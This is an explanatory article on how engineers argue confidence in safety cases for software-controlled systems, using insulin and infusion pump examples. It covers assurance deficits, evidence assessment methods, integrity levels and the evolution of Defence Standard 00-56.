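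Hawkins and colleagues develop only part of the example, so the part about a possible wrong version has no support. An author in a real project would want to deal with that part first, because people mix up versions more often than word processors corrupt them. The evidence should also be easy to get from the records of which version the engineers approved and which they built.

The claim that patients are responsible generalises about a large group, and a single patient who tampers with a pump can come to harm. The lack of reports is not reassuring either, since a patient who has altered a pump has an obvious reason to keep quiet about it. The pump's checks on itself are what matter, but the example gives no evidence to support "with a high probability". Some alterations might also disable the checks.

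The claim about the checks may also be in the wrong argument. A mechanism that detects a modified pump and raises an alarm protects the patient from harm, so by the 2011 rule it should be in the safety argument. Here it appears only in the confidence argument, as a reason to trust a document. If the checks matter that much, an author should put them in the safety argument, with their own evidence and claim points, and refer to them from the confidence argument. Otherwise a reviewer who reads only the safety argument will not know that the pump depends on them.

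So even Hawkins and colleagues' own illustration gives a sceptic little reason to accept the design document, partly because they do not present it as a finished argument. It does show that an author can complete the pattern with claims that sound like reasons but give little support, since the pattern only specifies what the author must address.

### What to look for in evidence

The pattern has blanks for the attributes of trustworthiness and the attributes of appropriateness, and Hawkins and colleagues do not fill them in. Two years earlier, Catherine Menon, Richard Hawkins and John McDermid, all at York, had offered some candidates in a paper on Defence Standard 00-56. York researchers were also writing fuller guidance on software for that standard, which Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, introduce as a Standard of Best Practice. The 2009 paper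 has six factors for weighing evidence, which an assessor could put as questions:

- **Replicability:** would somebody who repeated the work get the same result?
- **Trustworthiness:** did the people who produced and handled the evidence do so without introducing flaws?
- **Coverage:** how thoroughly does the evidence examine the things it deals with?
- **Scope:** how much of the claim does the evidence deal with at all?
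- **Independence:** could one mistake spoil several items of evidence?
- **Reinforcement:** do several items support the same part of the claim, so that each adds to the others?

Scope and coverage are easy to confuse. Suppose the claim is that a certain failure cannot occur in any of a system's ten operating modes. If engineers thoroughly test only modes one to six, their evidence has excellent coverage of those modes, but its scope is too narrow because it has no bearing on the other four. If they test all ten modes but exercise only half the code in each, the scope is right but the coverage is poor.

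Gaps in coverage and gaps in scope need different remedies. Extra tests in mode three improve coverage but not scope. If the engineers also analyse modes one to six mathematically, the analysis reinforces the tests of those modes, but modes seven to ten still have no evidence. Readers can't tell from a single figure, such as "60% tested", which problem there is.

In *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013) draw a similar distinction using the example of a system that must meet ten safety requirements. They compare ways of assigning the requirements to mathematical verification and testing. If each method addresses all ten, the two lines of support are alternatives. If verification addresses the first three and testing the other seven, they are disjoint. If verification addresses the first four and testing the fourth to the tenth, they overlap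 on the fourth.

Ayoub and colleagues want a reviewer to read the confidence argument for each item of evidence, then give one number for how far they believe the evidence is sufficient and another for how far they believe it is insufficient. Considering both is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Ayoub and colleagues see this bias as one of the main problems with the Nimrod safety case. In their example, a reviewer gives 0.5 to sufficient and 0.2 to insufficient, leaving 0.3 undecided.

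Suppose a reviewer gives those figures to both verification and testing, and that each addresses all ten requirements. Ayoub and colleagues combine such judgements with a formula known as Dempster's rule. It multiplies the two sets of figures together, discards the combinations in which one item counts as sufficient and the other as insufficient, and rescales the rest:

- The discarded combinations come to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2.
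- The combinations that favour "sufficient" come to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.
- Rescaling gives 0.55 / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.69.

Belief has risen from 0.5 to 0.69 because the two items reinforce each other. But the formula assumes that they are independent. If the verifiers and the testers both worked from requirements containing the same mistake, the increase is not justified.

When the two methods address different requirements, Ayoub and colleagues average the reviewer's belief in each method, weighted by how many requirements it covers. This seems too generous. If a reviewer has 0.9 belief in the verification of three requirements and 0.5 belief in the testing of the other seven, the average is 0.62. But the claim is that the system meets all ten requirements, and a reviewer with only 0.5 belief in seven of them can hardly have more in all ten.

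### A checklist of doubts for each kind of evidence

The 2011 pattern requires authors to identify deficits but gives them little help in finding them. *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices* (Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, 2012) offers a checklist called the common characteristics map. The researchers developed it while working on another kind of drug pump, which lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. Infusion pumps of all kinds had a poor record. The researchers count 87 recalls and 56,000 reports of adverse events between 2005 and 2009, with deaths in 1% of the reports and serious injuries in 34%.

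*Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, by Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, describes how the team developed the pump's software. They took a reference model of such a pump, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and translated it into a form that UPPAAL, a program designed to search all of a model's possible behaviours, could check against the safety requirements. Another tool then generated most of the software from the checked model.

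The safety argument for this pump says, roughly, that the software meets its requirements because the model does and the software came from the model. The confidence argument has to explain why anybody should trust the tools and the way the team used them. Having written one such argument, the researchers noticed that the same kinds of doubt kept returning for the same kinds of evidence, so they collected them in a map. An author uses it in these steps:

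1. Choose an item of context or evidence in the safety argument and find its type on the map.
2. Write out the characteristics that the map lists under that type.
3. If a characteristic refers to something else that needs justifying, find that on the map and repeat.
4. Turn the result into a confidence argument, which has almost the same shape.
5. Look for branches that do not end in evidence. These are the assurance deficits.

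*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives an example of what the map contains. If the evidence is the result of a process, the author has to consider the language, tool and mechanism used, and the documents or other artefacts involved. For the UPPAAL check of the painkiller pump, the language is the one in which the team wrote the model, the tool is UPPAAL, and the artefacts include the model. That model was translated by hand from the FDA's version, so the author has to go through the map again to justify the translation.

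This is a practical answer to where deficits come from, and it lets the author stop when every branch of the confidence argument ends in evidence or a recorded gap. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, a 2024 interview study of 19 practitioners, suggests that the format would be familiar, as checklists were among their most common methods, along with review and looking for reasons why a claim might fail.

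The map covers only context and evidence, not inferences, so in the pump argument it would not have led an author to consider the patient who misses a meal. Ayoub and colleagues also apply it only to trustworthiness and describe appropriateness as similar, which is hard to reconcile with the York view that appropriateness is the harder of the two to argue. The map generalises from experience with one kind of pump and one way of developing software, so it may omit doubts that did not arise there. Because each entry can lead to others, the confidence argument can grow quickly, and Guiochet and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may produce complex confidence cases.

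*A Systematic Approach to Justifying Sufficient Confidence in Software Safety Arguments* (2012), the full account of the method, demonstrates it on a running example. Such an example can show that authors are able to follow the steps, but only a comparison with authors who had no map would show whether the map helps them find more deficits.

### Putting the pieces together

Once the author has written a confidence argument for each claim point, Hawkins and colleagues want them combined into one. Its top claim is that there is sufficient confidence in the safety argument, and three claims support it: that there is sufficient confidence in all the inferences, all the context and all the evidence. This step mostly organises arguments that have already been written. The more interesting questions require looking at more than one claim point.

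One of these is whether deficits offset one another. An author who uses CC6 excuses a gap in one place because of evidence in another, as when the pump's tests make up for possible corruption in the design document. Hawkins and colleagues want the overall confidence argument to justify such trades, but the trades can be circular. The argument about the design document might rely on the tests, while the argument about the tests relies on the design document to show that the testers expected the right results. Each argument looks reasonable when read separately, but together they support nothing, and only someone who reads both can notice this.

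Several lines of evidence may also share a deficit. The painkiller pump has both mathematical verification and testing, but both could depend on the same translation of the FDA's model. The team checked the translated model and generated software from it. They then ran the same test sequences through a model and the finished pump, and compared the results. Suppose the translator misread a time limit. The check could still succeed, and the software would contain the same error. If the testers compared the pump with the translated model, the tests would still pass. Ayoub and colleagues say that a rigorous procedure made every part of the translation traceable, which is a reason to think such a mistake is unlikely. But the verification, the software and the tests would then all depend on that procedure, so it deserves more scrutiny than any one of them would suggest.

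There is no standard method for answering either question. An author could list every document, tool and person that appears in more than one confidence argument, and every place where one argument relies on another. Hawkins and colleagues say it is useful to examine shared deficits and that the overall argument needs to address offsetting ones, but they give no pattern or example for either.

They also concede that in a large safety argument it may not be practical to write a confidence argument for every assertion. The published part of the insulin pump argument covers one unfinished branch for a small device. It has 11 goals and ten claim points, three for inferences and seven for context. The inference pattern has four goals before the author deals with any particular deficit, and the evidence pattern, which Hawkins and colleagues also use for context, has nine. Applying both patterns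 in full would take 75 goals, and each remaining deficit would add as many as three more.

Authors therefore have to choose, and Hawkins and colleagues advise them to start with the assertions that matter most to the main arguments about reducing risk, and to be careful about what they leave out. This advice is sensible, but it ranks assertions by importance without considering how doubtful they are. In the pump argument, ACP.S1 would come near the front because the whole case rests on the step from hazards to safety, although Hawkins and colleagues consider its confidence argument simple to write. The definition of a commanded infusion, which is ambiguous about Bluetooth attacks, would come much later. An author with limited time might do better to list doubts quickly at every claim point first, then concentrate on the important assertions that are also doubtful.

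## How assurance deficits are found and recorded

The doubts an author should list at each claim point depend on how an assurance deficit is defined, and York researchers have defined it in two ways. In 2009, they defined it as the difference between the assurance a claim requires and the assurance its author has achieved. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues defined it as any gap in knowledge that rules out total confidence.

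Suppose the insulin pump keeps a log of doses, which a doctor reads every few months, and the claim is that the log records every dose correctly. The engineers have tested it, but not on every path through the code. This gap in their knowledge is a deficit under the 2011 definition. But a mistake in the log is unlikely to hurt anybody, so the manufacturer requires only moderate confidence in the claim. The tests provide that, so there is no deficit under the 2009 definition.

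Suppose the manufacturer's next model uses the log to calculate each new dose. The claim now needs much more confidence, and the same tests no longer provide enough, even though what is known about the log has not changed. An engineer who had listed only shortfalls for the earlier model would have no record of the untested paths.

The definitions can also disagree the other way round. If the testers discover that the log loses a dose whenever somebody changes the battery, they know the claim is false, so they no longer have a gap in their knowledge, but the shortfall is larger than before.

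Menon and colleagues use both meanings within a few lines. They write that there is a deficit if assurance is insufficient, then describe a deficit as a lack of information that is almost inevitable and that an author can justify. These are hard to combine, because if someone has properly justified a deficit, the assurance seems sufficient after all. The 2011 definition avoids this problem. It is also more useful for finding deficits, because an author can look for them before anybody has decided how much confidence is enough.

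### Guidewords for each step of the argument

Menon and colleagues trace assurance deficits to the decisions an author makes while building an argument. The author decides how to word a claim, which strategy to use, what context to give and which evidence to cite, and each decision can leave something out.

In 2009 Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly proposed a way to check these decisions, borrowed from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) that chemical engineers use on plant designs. A HAZOP team applies a fixed list of guidewords to one part of the plant at a time, such as a coolant pipe. For "none", the team considers what would happen with no flow, for "more" with too much flow, and for "other than" with the wrong liquid in the pipe.

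Hawkins and Kelly applied the guidewords none, more, less, as well as, part of and other than to the six steps of Kelly's method for building a GSN argument. In the first five steps, the author states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, defines the basis for that strategy and writes the smaller claims that carry it out. The author repeats these steps for the smaller claims until evidence can support them directly, and citing it is the sixth step. For the insulin pump, the guidewords might lead to entries like these:

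| Step | Guideword | What the author might have done | What nobody would then know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Less | Claimed that the software never commands too large a dose, when the claim above needs the pump never to deliver one | Whether a leaking valve could deliver insulin without a command |
| 2. Define its terms | None | Left "routine use" undefined | Whether the case covers patients who swim with the pump on |
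| 3. Choose a strategy | Other than | Argued over the pump's components instead of its hazards | Whether components that all work properly could still harm the patient together |
| 4. Define the basis for the strategy | Part of | Used a hazard list that covers the pump but not its charger | Whether the charger could give the patient a shock |
| 5. Write the smaller claims | Part of | Covered the background supply and mealtime doses but not priming | Whether priming could push insulin into the patient |
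| 6. Cite the evidence | As well as | Cited tests of software that had a diagnostic program running alongside it | Whether the software keeps to its timing without that program |

In the first entry, the claim is too weak, because it could be true and well supported while the claim above it is false. Checking the evidence for the software will not reveal this, because there is nothing wrong with that evidence. The guideword "more" leads to the opposite problem, a claim that is too strong. If the author claims that the pump could not deliver too much insulin even after a patient had taken it apart, this amply supports the claim above, but the engineers will struggle to find evidence for it.

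Unlike the checklist by Ayoub and colleagues, the guidewords also cover inferences. At the step from excess insulin to low blood sugar, "less" prompts the author to consider what else lowers blood sugar, which might well have brought to mind the patient who misses a meal.

Applying six guidewords at each of six steps gives 36 prompts for one claim that the author follows down to its evidence. Some prompts lead nowhere, and others overlap, since it is hard to say whether a missing hazard is a case of "less" or "part of". This does little harm, because the guidewords are only meant to make the author stop and look. A bigger concern is that a HAZOP is normally done by a team whose members know different things about the plant, while an author working alone will tend to come up with doubts they already had.

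### Three questions about an item of evidence

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, gave the sixth step a method of its own. Their complaint was about guidance such as IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which lists suitable types of evidence without explaining why those types are enough for a particular claim. They want the author to take a claim and its proposed evidence and answer three questions:

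1. Can this type of evidence support the claim?
2. Can this particular item support it?
3. Can the author trust the item to do what it should?

If the answer to a question is yes, the author goes on to the next one. If it is no, the author has to find other evidence or change the argument, and start again. Often the answer is unclear, and then the author may need what Hawkins and Kelly call backing, which is argument and evidence about the evidence. An assured safety argument would keep this backing in its confidence argument.

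Some assurance deficits are inherent in the type of evidence. Suppose the claim is that the software always produces a certain output when it should. Test cases may not cover every situation in which the output is due. Analysis depends on a model of the software and assumptions about the hardware, either of which could be wrong. Reviewers can catch mistakes in the code, but their judgements are subjective and they cannot directly show that the software meets the requirement. Years of trouble-free use may have taken place under different conditions.

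Hawkins and Kelly list relevance, context and assumptions, coverage, and depth as factors to consider for a particular item of evidence. As an example of an assumption, a failure analysis may rely on a partition that stops one part of the software from interfering with another. If the finished system has no such partition, even a careful analysis does not apply to it. Depth is the level of design detail that the evidence examines. Integration testing, which checks how the parts of a program work together, has the wrong depth for a claim about the structure of the code.

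To judge whether the evidence can be trusted, the author describes the process that produced it, including the people, tools and inputs, and applies guidewords to each. For a set of functional tests, "less" applied to people means that the testers were not competent enough. "As well as" means that the developers also tested their own software. "Other than" applied to the test cases means that somebody wrote down the wrong expected output. The author then turns each deviation into a claim to support in the confidence argument, for instance that the development and testing teams are independent.

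The author can apply guidewords only to things in the description. Hawkins and Kelly's example for functional tests covers the people, tools, written procedure and test cases, but not the software under test, for which the guideword "other than" would mean the wrong version. They treat wrong versions as a problem of relevance, under the second question. A year later, Hawkins and colleagues treated the wrong version of the pump's design document as a problem of trustworthiness. Either classification works, but an author who takes the trustworthiness list from one paper and the appropriateness list from the other could miss the problem.

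Hawkins and Kelly report "encouraging results" from applying the approach in case study work, but give no details. They planned further validation.

### Looking for counter-evidence

Defence Standard 00-56 requires people to challenge a safety case throughout the system's life. It uses the term "counter-evidence" for newly discovered evidence that could undermine an accepted argument. A list of assurance deficits helps direct the search for counter-evidence, as in the example of the program without a control flow analysis.

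Each completed test of that program shows only that it returned a value for one input. Any infinite loop must occur under conditions that those tests did not cover. Suppose the program controls the insulin pump and waits for two successive blood sugar readings to agree before it calculates a dose. On a test bench the readings are steady and the wait ends at once, but in a patient who is out running, the readings might keep changing and the wait might never end.

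An engineer who starts from the gap would list the program's loops and work out what has to happen for each one to end, which leads to the sensor loop fairly quickly. One who just wants more confidence might run another thousand tests on the same bench.

The control flow analysis can find a loop with no exit, but the sensor loop has an exit that the program might never reach. The analysis would therefore narrow the deficit to a lack of evidence that the sensor loop ends when the readings fluctuate. This is a much better entry for a list of deficits than "no analysis of infinite loops", because an engineer can see what to do about it.

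Menon and colleagues also point out that if engineers on a similar project found counter-evidence in the same place, the harm it did there indicates how much the gap matters in the current one. They want managers to see evidence of a search for counter-evidence before accepting a safety argument.

If the engineers find readings that make the loop run forever, the assurance deficit becomes a known fault in the pump. Any justification they wrote for not knowing whether the loop ends does not cover this fault, so they have to go back to the design and the hazards.

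### What to write down

The three kinds of assertion in the safety argument give a simple way to sort deficits, and the sorting is useful because different gaps need different remedies:

- **Inference:** the argument overlooks the patient who misses a meal. The author needs a new branch in the safety argument or a change to the pump. More evidence that the dose is accurate would not help.
- **Context:** the hazard list may be missing a hazard. Somebody has to look for hazards in another way, for instance in reports about earlier pumps. Better evidence about the hazards already on the list would not help.
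- **Evidence:** the tests miss some paths through the code. The engineers can run more tests or add a different type of evidence. Better records of the tests they have already run would not help.

Hawkins and colleagues describe four ways to mitigate a deficit. The engineers can change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup when they cannot practically show that the software has the properties it needs. They can change how people operate the system by limiting the conditions of use. Whoever writes the safety argument can change it, perhaps by adding an independent source of evidence. Finally, the engineers can generate more evidence for the confidence argument, for example by testing more of the software's functions.

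Of these actions, a hardware limit on the dose protects the patient even if the doubt about the software turns out to be justified, while gathering more evidence changes only what people know about the pump.

Menon and colleagues say the most about paperwork. When developers cannot justify a deficit, they must tell management in good time and assess its effects in a report. A second report describes techniques for dealing with the deficit, how they might fit into the safety management plan, and how much assurance each would add. The project must also record who took part in the decision and keep the supporting documents. These requirements apply only to deficits that have become a problem for the project. The many smaller ones also need a record, and none of the York papers combines everything into one form.

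The form below combines their requirements with some additions, and the last column shows which is which. The entries are for the sensor loop.

| Field | Example entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion affected | The test results are enough to show that the software always returns a dose | Hawkins and colleagues, who attach a claim point to each assertion |
| Gap | Nobody has shown that the sensor loop ends when readings fluctuate | Hawkins and colleagues, who list the deficits at each claim point |
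| Possible effect | The software hangs; if the motor is running at the time, the patient could get an overdose | Menon and colleagues, who ask for local and system effects |
| Action taken | Tests with readings from people exercising; a separate timer that stops the motor and restarts the software after a hang | Hawkins and colleagues for the kinds of action; Menon and colleagues for comparing them |
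| Residue | Some patients' readings may fluctuate more than those in the tests | Hawkins and colleagues, who call this a residual deficit |
| Justification | The timer stops the motor before a hang could cause a harmful dose | Menon and colleagues, who require an explicit justification in all cases |
| Owner | The lead software engineer | Mostly synthesis: Menon and colleagues record who made the decision, but name nobody to look after the deficit later |
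| Trigger for review | A new sensor, any change to the timer, or a report of unexplained restarts | Synthesis: York guidance has triggers for reviewing the whole safety case, but not for single deficits |

The action reduces the deficit, while the justification gives the reason for accepting what remains, so it is worth keeping the two distinct. For example, "we ran more tests" describes an action but does not explain why the remaining deficit is acceptable. Whether the reason is good enough is a separate judgement, based on the deficit's impact and the cost of reducing it.

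The last two fields matter because justifications go out of date. Here the justification depends entirely on the timer. A few years later, an engineer who has never seen the timer do anything might remove it to save battery power. If the record names the timer as a trigger, the engineer has some chance of finding out what it was for.

A trigger could also be a date. Under the guidance that Menon and colleagues describe, managers go on to judge a safety argument if its developers consider every deficit either justified as far as possible so far or likely to be justified by planned work. Developers who are behind schedule have a reason to be optimistic about planned work. If the record gives a date for that work, somebody can check whether it was done.

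### Hawkins's method of challenges

In 2025 Hawkins described a method for safety cases in which authors challenge their own argument while they build it. In current practice, he says, authors generally leave the search for weaknesses to reviewers, who see the safety case when it is finished. This encourages authors to think only about the points in its favour, and design changes are expensive by the time reviewers find a weakness.

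The safety case author uses Kelly's six steps to draft one level of the argument and treats it as a proposal. Before going further down, the author looks for challenges to everything on that level, then chooses and carries out a response to each. Independent reviewers read the safety case at suitable points in the project. After approval, somebody has to keep checking whether it is still valid.

A challenge can be a reason to think that a claim is false or that its support is inadequate. Hawkins gives the example of a claim that engineers have identified all the threats to a system, supported by a structured brainstorm. A known threat missing from their register counts directly against the claim. If brainstorming is a bad way to find threats, the claim could still be true, but the brainstorm is no longer a reason to believe it. A challenge can also fail, for instance if the missing threat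 could not occur where the system operates. Other writers on safety cases call both kinds of challenge defeaters.

An author does not need evidence for a challenge in order to raise it, as long as it is realistic and would matter. There are five possible responses: rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, write a confidence argument, write an argument about operation, or arrange to monitor the system in use. At the top level of an infusion pump argument, Hawkins raises five challenges:

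| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about how the engineers produced the document |
| Somebody may modify the pump | A rebuttal, citing tests before release that show the pump is tamper-proof |
| People may use the pump in an unplanned way | An operational argument about the user manual, training and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the engineers looked for hazards, and an operational argument about reporting new ones |
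| People have had allergic reactions to earlier pumps, and the log does not mention this | A change: the engineers add the hazard to the log, and the author adds a claim about it to the argument |

Hawkins keeps the separate confidence argument and regards the separation as essential to the method. Unlike in 2011, an author writes a piece of confidence argument only when a challenge calls for one. The top level of the 2011 pump argument had five assurance claim points, and the 2025 version has two, along with two operational claim points. This does much to solve the problem of size.

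A doubt gets attention only if it occurs to somebody. One of the removed assurance claim points, ACP.S1, covered the step from the separate hazards to the safety of the whole pump. A reader cannot tell whether Hawkins found that step sound or did not consider it. He accepts that an author may find no significant challenges at some levels, and says that checking builds confidence. But it can only build a reader's confidence if the author records that the check took place.

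The responses in the example are also open to challenge. To show that the design document matches the manufactured pump, Hawkins argues that qualified engineers wrote it, someone independent reviewed it, and the company manages its documents rigorously. All of this could be true even if the factory builds a slightly different pump. The argument lacks the obvious evidence, a comparison of the document with some pumps from the production line.

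The allergic reactions raise a different problem. Adding the hazard to the log deals with that hazard, but engineers following the process that produced the log missed it even though it was already known from earlier pumps. That gives reason to doubt the process. The confidence argument for the log still includes the claim that the process is rigorous, with no explanation of the miss, so a sceptical reader would want to know what else the process missed.

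The 2011 version of the example records tampering as a residual deficit and gives reasons for tolerating it. In the 2025 version, tests defeat the tampering challenge, and it disappears from the main diagram. But the testers can only have tried the kinds of tampering they thought of, so a small gap remains. Hawkins wants authors to keep the history of challenges and rebuttals in a separate view that readers can switch on, because it shows that somebody looked for problems. That history would still show tampering as closed, so an author who uses his method would do well to enter any doubt that remains after a challenge is defeated in the deficit record.

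Hawkins names three reasons to re-examine an approved safety case: new counter-evidence, changes to the system or its use, and findings from routine safety management. Operators may have to restrict the system or stop using it while the consequences are assessed.

So far he has shown the method only on the pump. He plans to try it on larger examples and to have independent developers assess whether they can apply it. Until then, it is hard to know how well authors will challenge arguments they have just written and want to finish.

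### Doubts that never reach the list

All of these methods start from what is already written down. Authors apply guidewords to the steps they have taken and raise challenges to the elements they have drawn. If nobody has thought that patients might wear the pump in an MRI scanner, the argument may contain nothing to prompt the thought. Menon and colleagues accept that there is too much information relevant to a system's safety for anybody to know all of it.

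The length of the list is also a poor guide to the quality of the argument. An author who lists 40 deficits may have looked harder than one who lists four, and if a regulator reacts badly to long lists, authors will soon submit shorter ones.

Two teams can partly check whether they have found all the deficits in an argument by listing them separately and comparing the lists, though none of the York papers proposes this. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers have also used it to estimate how many faults software inspectors missed. Suppose one team finds 12 deficits, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and the teams have found 14 between them, so they have probably missed about one. If only four were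 on both lists, the estimate would be 30, with 18 found and 12 missed.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every deficit is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Engineers with the same training tend to have the same doubts, which makes the overlap between their findings larger and the estimate of what they missed too low.

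## How much confidence is required under Defence Standard 00-56 and integrity levels

A record of assurance deficits shows what the engineers do not know about a system. To judge whether they know enough, a manager also needs some idea of how much confidence the system requires. An airliner's flight controls clearly require more confidence than its reading lights, but it is hard for a customer to specify the required level in a contract.

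Many standards use integrity levels to set how much confidence is required. Engineers assess the risk, which determines the level, and each level requires a list of work. The alternative is to require evidence in proportion to the risk and leave the contractor to persuade the customer that there is enough. Britain's Ministry of Defence has tried both in successive issues of Defence Standard 00-56.

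### How a risk becomes a list of work

IEC 61508 starts from the gap between the risk a machine poses without protection and the risk people will tolerate. If an unprotected pressure vessel would burst once in 10 years and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years, its shutdown system may fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range of failure probabilities. One failure in 2,000 falls within SIL 3, which runs from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

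For a valve that wears out, engineers can estimate the failure probability from records of similar valves and compare it with the target. Software does not wear out but fails when certain conditions trigger a mistake that was always there, and no table shows how often that will happen. So for software, IEC 61508 lists techniques and grades how strongly it recommends them at each level. At SIL 1, for example, it recommends tests that exercise every branch of the code. At SIL 3 it highly recommends them, and a developer who leaves them out has to explain why.

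DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, sets the level according to the worst effect a failure could have on the flight. At each level, the developer has to meet a number of objectives, such as showing that the tests cover every requirement.

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
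| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every decision, with each condition in it shown to change the outcome by itself |

The insulin pump can show what the last column means in practice, even though it is not an aircraft. Suppose the pump must stop if the patient presses stop, if blood sugar is low, or if blood sugar is falling fast. The programmer mistakenly makes it stop only if the patient presses stop, or if blood sugar is both low and falling fast.

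At Level C, one test is enough to exercise the line of code that stops the pump. The tester presses stop and the pump stops. Level B adds a test in which nothing is wrong and the pump keeps running. Both tests pass without revealing the mistake. Level A requires at least four tests of this decision, including one in which blood sugar is low but not falling fast. In that test the pump keeps delivering insulin, so the tester finds the mistake.

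Testers at Level C must also check the software against its requirements, so a careful tester would probably have tried low blood sugar anyway. The extra rule at Level A catches the cases where no one tried it.

Other standards set the integrity level differently. The Ministry of Defence points out in its guidance, Part 2 of *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), that ISO 26262, the standard for cars, also takes account of controllability, which is how well a driver could cope with the failure. The same function could therefore have quite different levels in different industries.

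### What it takes to read a level as confidence

Strictly speaking, a level is a target and some work associated with it. People easily read it as a measure of confidence and assume that Level A software deserves a great deal of trust. That may be true, but only if many conditions hold.

The engineers must have assessed the hazard correctly, since the integrity level depends only on that assessment. The work required at that level must leave fewer mistakes in the software than less demanding work would. Fewer mistakes must also mean fewer dangerous failures, which is not always true. A program with one mistake in the code that calculates every dose is worse than a program with 50 mistakes in the code that draws the menu. Finally, the work must be relevant to the particular claim being made. Testing every branch of the code is good evidence for some claims, but almost no evidence that the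 software responds in time.

The Ministry of Defence's guidance states that integrity generally cannot be observed, because it is a property of how people design, build and maintain a system. Part 1 of the Ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which contains the requirements, describes integrity in two ways. The list of definitions describes design integrity as the extent to which a design is free from dangerous flaws. A note on safety functions describes integrity as the rigour of the development process, which stands in for an absolute probability of failure. An integrity level can specify that rigour, but the people who fly in an aircraft care whether its design has dangerous flaws.

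A developer who works to an integrity level can usually assume that rigorous development leads to freedom from flaws. In an assured safety argument, that step would be an asserted inference, and the author would have to justify it.

### How Defence Standard 00-56 dropped its levels

On 5 April 1991 the Ministry of Defence issued two interim standards, 00-56 for safety management and 00-55 for software. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996) replaced interim 00-56, and its *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997) replaced interim 00-55. The 1996 standard had its own four integrity levels, S1 to S4. For the most critical software, the 1997 standard called for formal methods, in which developers write the specification as mathematics and prove that the program meets it.

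In December 2004 the Ministry replaced the 1996 issue with Interim Issue 3, which set goals in place of levels and methods. Issue 4 followed in June 2007. According to its revision note, the Ministry was only clarifying the text and removing the word "interim", so the real change came in 2004. Menon and colleagues sum up the standard as stating what the contractor has to achieve but not how.

The main goal of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) is a safety case. The standard defines assurance as adequate confidence and evidence, through due process, that the system meets its safety requirements. The 1996 issue used integrity levels. The 2007 issue instead requires the contractor's safety management effort, the argument in the safety case, and the quantity and quality of the evidence to be "commensurate" with the potential risk, the complexity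 of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances.

"Potential risk" here means the risk before anyone acts to reduce it. A dangerous machine with excellent safeguards therefore still needs a thorough safety case. This is sensible because the case has to show that the safeguards work.

A further clause requires the evidence for each safeguard to be in proportion to how much that safeguard reduces the risk. Suppose the insulin pump without protection would give a serious overdose once in 1,000 patient-years. A limit on the dose cuts this to once in 100,000, and an alarm then cuts it to once in 200,000. The limit reduces the risk a hundredfold and the alarm only halves what is left, so the contractor should put most of the work into showing that the limit is reliable. Integrity levels can be cruder if the developer gives one level to a whole piece of software, including the parts that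 hardly matter.

The goal-based standard also improves on integrity levels by taking unfamiliarity into account. Engineers on a Level A project have to meet the same 71 objectives whether they are building their tenth autopilot or the first of a new kind, but the goal-based standard would require them to do more for the new kind. Guidance reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec sorts systems by whether the problem and the solution are each familiar. Automating a task that people used to do by hand is an unfamiliar solution to a familiar problem, and the contractor has to justify it. If both are unfamiliar, the contractor needs much more detailed analysis and argument, and deeper evidence.

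The 2004 and 2007 issues let a contractor work out that one system needs more evidence than another, but they give no scale for how much either needs. The guidance in GlobalSpec implies this, since it makes acceptance of the safety case the "ultimate test" of whether the evidence is adequate. The contractor therefore finds out how much was enough only when the customer accepts the case, which is late to find out. The Ministry's answer, in the same passage, is that the two sides should keep talking throughout the project.

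One practical question was whether evidence produced for a civil standard would also satisfy 00-56. Evans and Kelly (2008), in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 and Civil Standards*, compared IEC 61508, DO-178B (the predecessor of DO-178C) and two related aviation standards with four principles they identified in Issue 4. One principle was that evidence should be commensurate with risk and complexity. The Ministry later built this kind of comparison into 00-56.

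### What changed by 2023

The Ministry issued new versions of both parts on 14 October 2023, as Part 1 Issue 8 and Part 2 Issue 6. They keep the goal-based approach but change several of the clauses about evidence.

| Question | Issue 4, 2007 | Part 1 Issue 8, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How much evidence? | In proportion to potential risk, complexity and unfamiliarity | No general formula in the safety case clauses; requirements for each safety function in proportion to its hazard |
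| What kind? | Objective where possible, and diverse | Objective where practicable, diverse and trustworthy; tests ordinarily preferable |
| What about evidence against the case? | Analyse any data from use that might refute it | Do engineering work capable of finding it, and review the case against data from use |

The new clause on safety functions is more concrete than the old formula. It requires either a minimum design integrity or a probability of failure for each function that a contractor relies on to control a hazard. The Ministry does not impose its own scheme of levels, because it wants contractors to use civil standards as far as possible.

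The 2007 requirements do not rank tests, analyses and reviews. They ask for diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument, and the contractor has to agree a strategy for this with the Ministry. The 2023 issue keeps diversity and adds a mild preference for tests, though a note accepts that tests cannot show everything. For a component with a very low target failure rate, the only practical evidence may be an analysis of how its parts can fail, combined with the manufacturer's failure data. Contractors have to name the most effective methods in their safety management plans, so the Ministry can object to a choice before anyone spends money on it.

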